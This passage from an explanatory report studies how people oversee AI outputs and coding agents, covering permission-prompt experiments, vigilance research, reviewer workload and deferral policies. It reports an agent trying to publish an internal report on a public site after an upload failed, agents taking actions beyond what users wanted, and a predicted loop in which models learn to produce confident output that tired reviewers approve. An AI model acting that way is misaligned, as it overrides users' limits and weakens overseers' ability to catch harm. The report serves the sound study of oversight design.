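Reviewers could also stop responding if a model flags the same kind of harmless case every day. For example, the civil servant might see a flag on every parliamentary question that fits two topics and start dismissing those flags without checking them. Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeated alerts about the same patient, and software could also suppress flags on items that a reviewer has already checked and approved.

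In other ways, hospital alarms differ from uncertainty flags. A monitor alarm interrupts a nurse who is doing something else, and it may be useless within a minute. A flag can wait in a queue, and checking it is the reviewer's main job, so an overloaded reviewer is more likely to fall behind or rush the checks than to not notice flags. (A request to approve an AI agent's next action is closer to a hospital alert, since the agent may have to stop until someone answers.) Because of these differences, it would be a mistake to expect acceptance to fall by 30% with each additional flag.

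When reviewers dismiss more and more flags, their organisation can look for the cause in its own records by having someone recheck a sample of the dismissed items. If the reviewers mostly dismiss flags that really are false, the dismissals are doing little harm and the flags need to be more accurate. If they dismiss true flags mainly at busy times, the likely cause is overload. If they dismiss true flags of one familiar type at any time of day, they have probably stopped reading flags of that type.

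## Do people approving an AI agent's actions notice the dangerous one?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, some of them irreversible. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, so a mistaken command can delete a database or publish private code. Many agents therefore stop before certain kinds of action and show a permission prompt containing the command, which the user must approve or refuse. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such approval steps in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

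A permission prompt, like a flag, asks a person to check something, but it is triggered by the kind of action rather than by a score. A prompt to delete a temporary file may therefore look much like a prompt to delete a customer database, and the user has to work out from the command whether it is dangerous.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured how often people notice a dangerous command when approving an agent's actions, and reported the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

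The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, in which a second model reviews each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

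Testers blocked 15% of the commands the check caught and only 5% of those it missed. If they had reviewed everything the check allowed and blocked the missed commands at the same 5% rate, the total caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. Later prompts may also have come from different kinds of work.

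Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures while announcing that the automated check would become the default for most subscribers. It did not report how often testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. The check probably didn't do better just by blocking everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted.

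A bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and lacked knowledge that a real user would have. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to, and a real user would know what she had agreed to. Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved partly because a model can't recover a preference that the user never wrote down. The experiment may therefore underestimate what people add to an automated check.

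The prompts carried no uncertainty signal either. The experiment measures whether people attend to requests, so it can't show how they would respond to a prompt marked as probably harmful. They might well check it, since people in the chemical-plant experiments kept checking alarms when they had time, even though the alarms were usually false.

Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

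Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The check was optional at the time, so the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks. A model graded the sessions.

### Why alert people miss rare dangers

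Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a long run of prompts does not explain most of the misses.

The best-known research on watching for rare events began in the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed German submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every 100 moves (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and then more slowly over a two-hour watch (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely, and a phone message encouraging people to try harder improved it sharply. Telling them in advance to expect more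 skips at a certain time made no difference.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) distinguish three possibilities: people may become worse at telling a signal from the background, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop paying attention for a while. Recent studies cited by Hemmerich and colleagues mostly support the last two.

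The vigilance decrement could help explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it does little to explain why the figure was only 17% to begin with. Mackworth's skips also lasted only a moment, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. In that respect, approving commands is more like screening luggage or mammograms.

In screening tasks, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Players of a search game studied by Mitroff and Biggs in *The ultra-rare-item effect* found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time,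 according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. This shift was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated.

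Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose each command gives a reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. For safe commands the impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for dangerous ones a curve of the same width centred on *d′*, the measure of sensitivity used for the graded alarms. If *b* is the base rate of dangerous commands, *F* the cost of refusing a safe one and *M* the cost of approving a dangerous one, she does best to refuse whenever her impression exceeds

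$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{F}{M}\right)$$

With *d′* = 3 and equal costs, this is how many dangerous commands she would approve:

| Base rate | Refuses above | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 79% |

She distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones equally well in every row. She approves a larger share of the dangerous ones when they are rare only because she treats an unnecessary refusal as just as bad as a disaster. If she treated a disaster as 999 times as bad, the logarithm would be zero at a base rate of 0.1%, and she would again approve only 7% of the dangerous commands. Testers in an artificial environment had no reason to weigh the two errors that way.

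Feedback may also make real users too lenient. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each item whether they had been right. A user who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, dozens of times a day. Clinicians' acceptance of most new reminders held steady over time, so decline isn't inevitable, but those reminders were useful far more often than commands are dangerous.

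Explaining misses by a stricter standard of evidence assumes that people are looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 60 people, attributes most such misses to wandering attention. People in search experiments know that their job is to find the target, but Anthropic's testers had come to write code, and some may have clicked "approve" without reading the command.

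### Why plans get more attention

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan can be unsuitable without being dangerous, and users often reject one to ask for a better version, so the gap doesn't directly measure how attentive they are. But if about two in five plans need changes, users have good reason to read them.

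*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers put effort into plans because correcting one early saved them from repairing code later. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. One said, "I don't care what it does in between," and several judged the finished work largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

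That assumption is risky because dangerous actions often arise when a plan fails. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped the action, but a user who had read only the plan to upload the report would have had no warning.

### Checking without finding the error

People can also miss an error after spending several minutes looking for it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

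Participants corrected the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Rarity can't explain the misses, since two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code. Nor can a lack of effort:

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
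| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

(They corrected the other two defects without going through all these stages.)

The most common failure was making a check that wasn't relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

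Participants rarely knew they had failed. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A confidence score for the whole program might not have helped much. It would mainly have prompted people to check, and they already made extra checks in 92% of these tasks but needed to know what to test. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants corrected 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28%. They still made extra checks about as often, but recognised the defect more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

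A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants corrected a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failing tests, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the second figure is weak evidence.

### Does agent design weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies build agents in a way that gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to judge the agent's actions while finishing her own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them, and requests approval so often that she stops paying attention. As she writes less code, she loses the skill she needs to judge the agent's code.

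Training could make the problem worse. If a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next model on it, that model learns to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approvals would become more common, but they would be weaker evidence that an action is safe.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about inattentive approval. The evidence for the loss of skill is weaker, because Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on early brain-activity measurements from people writing essays with AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at correcting silent defects, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a prediction.

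One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than authorising one step of a plan already under way. Claude Code's usage figures suggest that people do adapt, but partly by turning off the approval prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or different work. Planting errors would also make errors less rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, but that may be acceptable for someone approving an agent's commands, since a false alarm often causes only a short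 delay.

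## How many flags can one reviewer check in a day?

The answer depends mostly on how long a check takes. Suppose *N* flags arrive each day and each takes *t* minutes to check. A reviewer who works *H* hours and can spend a share *u* of them checking will keep up only if

$$N\,t \le 60\,H\,u$$

The share *u* is below 1 because people need breaks and have other work to do. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people supervising vehicles performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would allow 5.6 hours of checking in an eight-hour day. The limit may be different for a reviewer whose flags can wait, but 70% is not obviously too low. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 19 American content moderators reported sorting potentially distressing images for 4.7 hours a day,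 in a working week of about 38 hours, though they may have spent some of the remaining time on other kinds of moderation.

### How long a check takes

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Raters who received a realistic mix of sentences averaged 25.2 checks an hour. Raters who received only sentences on which an AI fact-checker had been unsure averaged 14.2, and 14.8 in a follow-up. Most of the slower raters also had material from the AI to read, so the harder sentences may not explain the whole difference. More experienced raters in a later wave were no faster, averaging 13.0.

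A reviewer's queue consists of outputs flagged as uncertain, so 14.2 checks an hour, or 4.2 minutes each, is the better guide. A manager who timed reviewers on ordinary outputs would probably expect too much of them.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a report that content moderators process 600 to 800 items a day, and assumes 100 an hour for short text posts. Security analysts work much more slowly. According to *SherAgent* (2026), they need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a high-severity alert, and hundreds arrive each day even after filtering. Two hundred alerts at ten minutes each would keep about six analysts busy.

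*Agentic Observability* (2026) reports how long people took to handle alerts about Adobe's e-commerce software over 12 weeks. Engineers who knew the software took 18.4 minutes per alert. Support analysts, who watched many services and knew each one less well, took 33.2 minutes.

| What the reviewer checks | Minutes per check | Checks in 5.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short text posts | 0.6 | 560 |
| AI-written sentences, realistic mix | 2.4 | 141 |
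| AI-written sentences, low confidence | 4.2 | 80 |
| High-severity security alerts | 10–20 | 17–34 |
| Software alerts, engineers | 18.4 | 18 |
| Software alerts, support analysts | 33.2 | 10 |

These figures are rough, partly because organisations measure time in different ways. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) points out that security teams have no standard method for measuring effort per alert, and that most industry figures give elapsed time. If an alert waits for an hour and then takes five minutes to check, the elapsed time is 65 minutes, but the reviewer has worked for only five. The paper estimates from experience that a low-severity alert takes two minutes to sort, five to analyse and three to write up.

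### Fewer flags or more reviewers

At 14.2 checks an hour, the 1,140 flags in the running example take about 80 hours to check, roughly twice as long as at two minutes each. The organisation can employ more reviewers or set a stricter threshold. This table shows what the same detector would flag at three thresholds, again assuming that the scores of good and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width:

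| Good outputs flagged | Errors flagged | Flags | Real errors among them | Hours to check | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1,140 | 160 (14%) | 80 | 14.3 |
| 2% | 53% | 302 | 106 (35%) | 21 | 3.8 |
| 0.3% | 26% | 80 | 52 (65%) | 5.6 | 1 |

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the 302-flag queue, or about 95 errors. The 1,140-flag queue contains more errors, so reviewers would catch more if they were equally careful with it. Even if the longer queue made them careless, they would still catch more as long as they found at least about 60% of its errors.

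Whether a looser threshold justifies the extra work depends on how much harm an uncaught error does. The looser threshold adds 838 flags, which contain 54 errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of those spend an extra 59 hours finding 49 errors, or about 73 minutes per error. The organisation would do better to let those errors through if each takes an hour to repair, as in the earlier example, but the 73 minutes are worth spending if an uncaught error could injure a patient.

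A signal that ranks outputs better reduces the work without this trade-off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 outputs a day, that difference means 96 more outputs to review. At 14.2 checks an hour, they would take nearly seven hours, which is more than one reviewer can do in a day.

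### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

When reviewers have more flags than they have time to check, they must skip some or check each one less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes evidence that patent examiners check less carefully when they have less time. After a promotion that reduced the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

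Something similar may be happening in code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output of code changes by using AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix did not rise. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had been unnecessary, or the company's automated reviewers caught what people missed. Some defects may also take longer to appear.

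*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects now write about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. Comments also declined on code with no detectable sign of AI authorship. Fewer comments suggest less attention, but they don't show that reviewers miss more errors.

Hiring more reviewers may only delay overload if the volume of AI output keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Naito assumes that reviewing capacity stays fixed after that increase.

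### Models of a tiring reviewer

The time budget assumes that the last check of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if it isn't. In this model, software called a guard decides which of an AI agent's actions to escalate, meaning send to a person for approval. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on its position ℓ in the sequence of actions that she reviews:

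$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here *C* is her capacity, the number of actions she can review before she starts to tire. With a capacity of 50, she catches every dangerous action among the first 50. Her reliability then falls to 80% at the 60th action, 50% at the 75th and 20% at the 90th, where it stays.

Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan judged that two thirds of them needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to escalate 72% of the actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating everything let 39% through. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy let 42% through and escalating everything let 57% through. Escalating too much tires the reviewer with harmless actions before the dangerous ones arrive, but a guard that escalates too little approves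 dangerous actions by itself.

The running example shows the same effect. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 50 has to go through the whole queue, however long it takes, and the errors are spread evenly through it:

| Flags | Errors among them | Average share caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 52 | 88% | 46 |
| 302 | 106 | 38% | 41 |
| 1,140 | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| 10,000 (everything) | 200 | 21% | 41 |

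The reviewer does 14 times as much work on 1,140 flags as on 80, and finds fewer errors.

This result depends on the order of the queue. If software put the most doubtful outputs first, the first 80 flags would be the same at every threshold, and checking more flags could only add to the errors found. A reviewer with a sorted queue can stop when her time runs out. Someone approving an agent's actions usually can't sort them, because they arrive one at a time, so unnecessary requests do more damage in that case.

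Turan acknowledges that the result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and that real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, as Anthropic's testers did. Any curve that falls steeply enough will make safety peak below full escalation, so the model can't be used to tell whether real reviewers tire that fast.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume a gentler decline. Their simulated experts improve over the first few items and then tire. Once the decline begins, accuracy after *n* items is

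$$w(n) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(n-m)}}$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* its steepness. For a set of images of colon tissue, values in the middle of the researchers' ranges give an expert who starts at 85% accuracy and peaks at about 95% after six images. Her accuracy falls to 80% by the 38th image and about 65% by the hundredth.

Their system, FALCON, learns a deferral rule for choosing whether the AI or the person should classify each image. Unlike earlier methods, it accounts for how many images the person has already classified. It also keeps the person's total workload within a set budget. On everyday photographs, FALCON averaged 74.0% accuracy across all possible divisions of the work, compared with 71.0% for the best of four methods that ignore fatigue. When the researchers trained every method for a single pattern of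 fatigue, FALCON led by 5.0 points with experts who tired quickly and by 0.8 points with experts who hardly tired.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their curves with clinical data. In an earlier study of people reading mammograms, the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, without rising first. FALCON still beat the other methods when the simulated expert followed this curve, but no real person worked with the system.

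The mammogram readers tired far less than Turan's simulated reviewer, whose reliability would fall from 100% to 20% over the same number of items. If a reviewer who starts by catching 90% of errors declined in proportion to the mammogram readers, she would still catch 76% at her hundredth flag, well above the 60% at which the long queue stops being worthwhile.

Fatigue also depends on the number of flags per reviewer, not the total. If 14 or 15 reviewers shared the 1,140 flags, each would check about 80, the same load as four reviewers sharing 302. The larger group would be about as tired as the smaller one and would find more errors. Fatigue is therefore a reason to prefer the short queue mainly when the organisation won't pay for enough staff to review the long one.

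### Supervising several agents at once

A person who oversees several AI agents at work has a further problem, because an agent may stand idle, or keep making a mistake, until she attends to it. Robotics researchers have studied this for decades. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out:

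$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IE}{IE} = \frac{NT}{IE} + 1$$

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. *IE*, the interaction effort, is roughly the time a person needs to get it working well again. If a coding agent works for 20 minutes between questions and each question takes five minutes to answer, the fan-out is five. Olsen and Goodrich suggest checking these estimates by giving a person more robots than she can handle and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. They also warn against maximising neglect time for its own sake, since a slower robot needs attention less often but may get less done.

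The formula assumes that the person responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell added the time *WT* that a vehicle spends waiting for her:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IE + WT} + 1$$

If each agent waits five minutes for an answer, the fan-out in the example falls from five to three. To measure waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft using one of four kinds of automated help. Estimates of how many aircraft a person could handle fell by 36% to 67% once they included waiting. The estimate fell least for a system that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each kind of help, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

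Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. An AI agent that stops and asks a question should reduce these delays. But an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing won't ask, so its overseer could still take a long time to notice the mistake.

In an experiment with 74 people, *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that vehicles also waited longer for attention when their operators were busy more of the time. Adding an agent can therefore delay the supervision of all the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one cause of this delay, in which an AI agent asks a question it could have answered itself while another agent waits with a question only the person can answer.

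Too little work can cause errors as well. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored three to nine simulated automated vehicles. They only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to someone else. They did best with five to seven and could cope with nine for a while. With only three, they often called for manual control when it wasn't needed.

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because the studies involved different amounts of interaction. Even for a known task, formulas for calculating this number tend to overestimate it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) attributes this to the gap between how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who misjudges that time will interrupt the robot too often or check on it too late.

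### Finding the limit for a particular job

There is no universal number of flags that a reviewer can check. The same 5.6 hours are enough for 560 short posts or ten unfamiliar software alerts. An organisation that wants a number for its own reviewers has to measure several things:

- **Minutes of work per check**, timed on flagged items and including the time to write up the result.
- **Hours a day that reviewers spend checking**, after breaks, meetings and other work.
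- **The share of errors that reviewers catch** at different daily loads, and early and late in the day.
- **The share of outputs that the system flags, alongside the share of errors that it misses.** *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) insists on reading the two together, because a system that dismissed every security alert would leave analysts with no work and miss every attack.
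- **The cost of a missed error** compared with the cost of a check.
- **For agents, how long each one works acceptably alone** and how long it waits for attention.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody knows about the errors everyone missed. An organisation could plant known errors in the queue, randomly assign reviewers different daily quotas and count how many of the planted errors they correct. The useful limit is the quota beyond which further flags lead to too few corrections to justify the time. This limit may be well below the number of flags reviewers can close in a day.

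## Which flags should reach a person, and in what form?

A reviewer who can check about 80 flags a day can't check all 1,140 that the running example produces. Unless the organisation hires at least 13 more reviewers, it needs a rule for choosing which flags she sees.

### Thresholds, queues and deferral

The simplest rule is the fixed threshold from the running example, but it does not limit the reviewer's workload. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed threshold on JEV, a commercial model that compares two AI answers and returns a verdict with a probability instead of text. Verdicts below the threshold went to a more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra. The same threshold sent it 25% of the comparisons in one benchmark and 65% in a harder one. If a person had reviewed those comparisons instead, the harder benchmark would have given them more than twice as much work.

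An organisation can set its threshold using outputs that people have already graded, but a bad threshold can look good on a small sample. When Li and colleagues chose a threshold from about 100 graded comparisons by taking the measured accuracy at face value, there was about a 45% risk that the result would be more than two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. Leaving a margin for sampling error cut that risk to about 5%.

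A ranked queue fixes the workload instead. Software sorts the outputs by score and the reviewer checks the first 80, which in the running example contain about 52 errors. But the queue stays the same length when the system gets worse. Suppose a faulty update doubles the number of wrong outputs from 200 to 400 a day. If the scores still follow the same bell curves, the first 80 flags now contain about 70 errors, and the number outside the queue rises from 148 to 330. The only warning is that the reviewer finds errors in 87% of her checks instead of 65%. A queue is also of little use for outputs that can't wait for sorting, such as an agent's next command.

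Learned deferral takes the reviewer's abilities into account. From past decisions, software estimates the chance *m* that the AI is right about an item, the chance *h* that the person would be right, and the number of minutes *t* that she would need. It then gives her the items where she adds most per minute:

$$\frac{h_i - m_i}{t_i} > \lambda$$

The developer raises λ until the selected items fit into her working day. FALCON, the fatigue-aware system tested on simulated experts, is a more elaborate version of this idea.

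Learned deferral depends on records of what people got right, which go out of date. Once the AI handles a type of item alone, nobody collects new evidence on whether a person would do better. People may also behave differently when they know the software sends them only hard cases, or when their screen shows them something new.

### The most uncertain output may not be worth checking

Sorting by uncertainty puts the outputs most likely to be wrong at the top. But a check is only useful if the reviewer can tell that the output is wrong, and some errors matter more than others. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is wrong, *s* the chance that she spoils it if it is right, and *L* the cost of an error. The average gain from a check, before counting her time, is

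$$G = L\,\bigl[\,p\,r - (1-p)\,s\,\bigr]$$

The part in brackets equals *h* − *m* in the deferral rule. Here are three invented items from the civil servant's queue, with costs in minutes of repair work:

| Item | *p* | *r* | *s* | *L* | Gain from a check | Time to check | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question that fits two topics | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60 | 3.0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Question with one clear topic | 10% | 90% | 1% | 60 | 4.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
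| Figure in a minister's briefing | 5% | 90% | 1% | 600 | 21.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

A queue sorted by uncertainty would put these in exactly the wrong order. The ambiguous question isn't worth checking, because a check takes four minutes and saves three on average. Two topics are reasonable answers, so she can hardly do better than the model at guessing which one the coders would choose.

Few organisations have numbers for *r* and *s*, which are the hardest to get, but a rough version of the rule needs only categories. For example, an organisation could send every figure in a ministerial briefing to a person, whatever its score, and let the software settle questions that fit two topics.

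### An experiment with five policies

The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues is an unusually direct test of what people add when software chooses their cases. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a $20 bonus. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true beside it, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand.

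People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, but people did better on some statements and worse on others. The researchers measured this with *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing a probability *x* that it is true. GPT-4o alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

| GPT-4o's probability that the statement is true | GPT-4o alone is right | A person who sees the probability is right |
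|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The best accuracy available for each statement is therefore

$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\; x,\; 1-x\}$$

The AI should decide when *x* is below 33% or above 69%, and a person should decide in between.

The shape of *V*(*x*) also determines what to show the person. The curve was roughly convex, bending upwards at both ends, so people who see 40% for some statements and 60% for others should do at least as well on average as people who see 50% for all of them. It is therefore best to show the exact probability. This argument assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on how the system arrived at it or worded it. If that is right, researchers can use a single experiment to predict how well people will do under untested policies.

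In September 2024, the researchers tested such predictions on about 2,000 new people. Each judged eight statements under each of five policies:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
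| People decide everything and see one of three levels (the "stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

(The times are averages over all statements, including those that took no human time because the AI decided them.)

Choosing the right cases for people to review mattered much more than showing them the AI's probability. The two policies that let the AI decide the cases it was confident about were the most accurate, and they took less than half the human time. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases made no significant difference, because GPT-4o was unsure about those cases and its probability gave them little information.

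The stoplight grouped the probabilities into three ranges and showed people the average for the relevant range (24%, 57% or 81%). It worked as well as showing the exact probability. This matters for organisations that want a person to make every decision, although people making every decision with the AI's help were about a percentage point less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than expected, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people. The experiment also shows why a deferral rule needs data on people using the actual display. An ordinary deferral method, using the records of people working without AI, would have predicted 61% accuracy on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false, but people who saw the stoplight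 got 73%.

People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they overrated their own evidence. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would raise it by only 0.1 points. By contrast, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight but didn't overrate their own reading.

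These results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues later calculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, using its answers to 5,000 of the statements and the *V*(*x*) from 2024. With web search, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. If people decided everything and saw Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%.

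People would add almost nothing here. Out of 1,000 statements, they would judge 139 and get about four more right than Sol would. At 47 seconds per statement, the average in the first experiment, each additional correct answer would take nearly half an hour of work.

Sol may be better than these figures suggest, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined were statements with a wrong or ambiguous label. But nobody tested people with Sol's probabilities, and the participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the statements. A reviewer who knows things that aren't in the AI's data would have a higher *V*(*x*), and a different share of cases would be worth sending to her. The experiment also treated every error as equally bad. It is good evidence against making people approve everything, but not for removing them from decisions where an occasional error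 is very harmful.

### One radiologist or two

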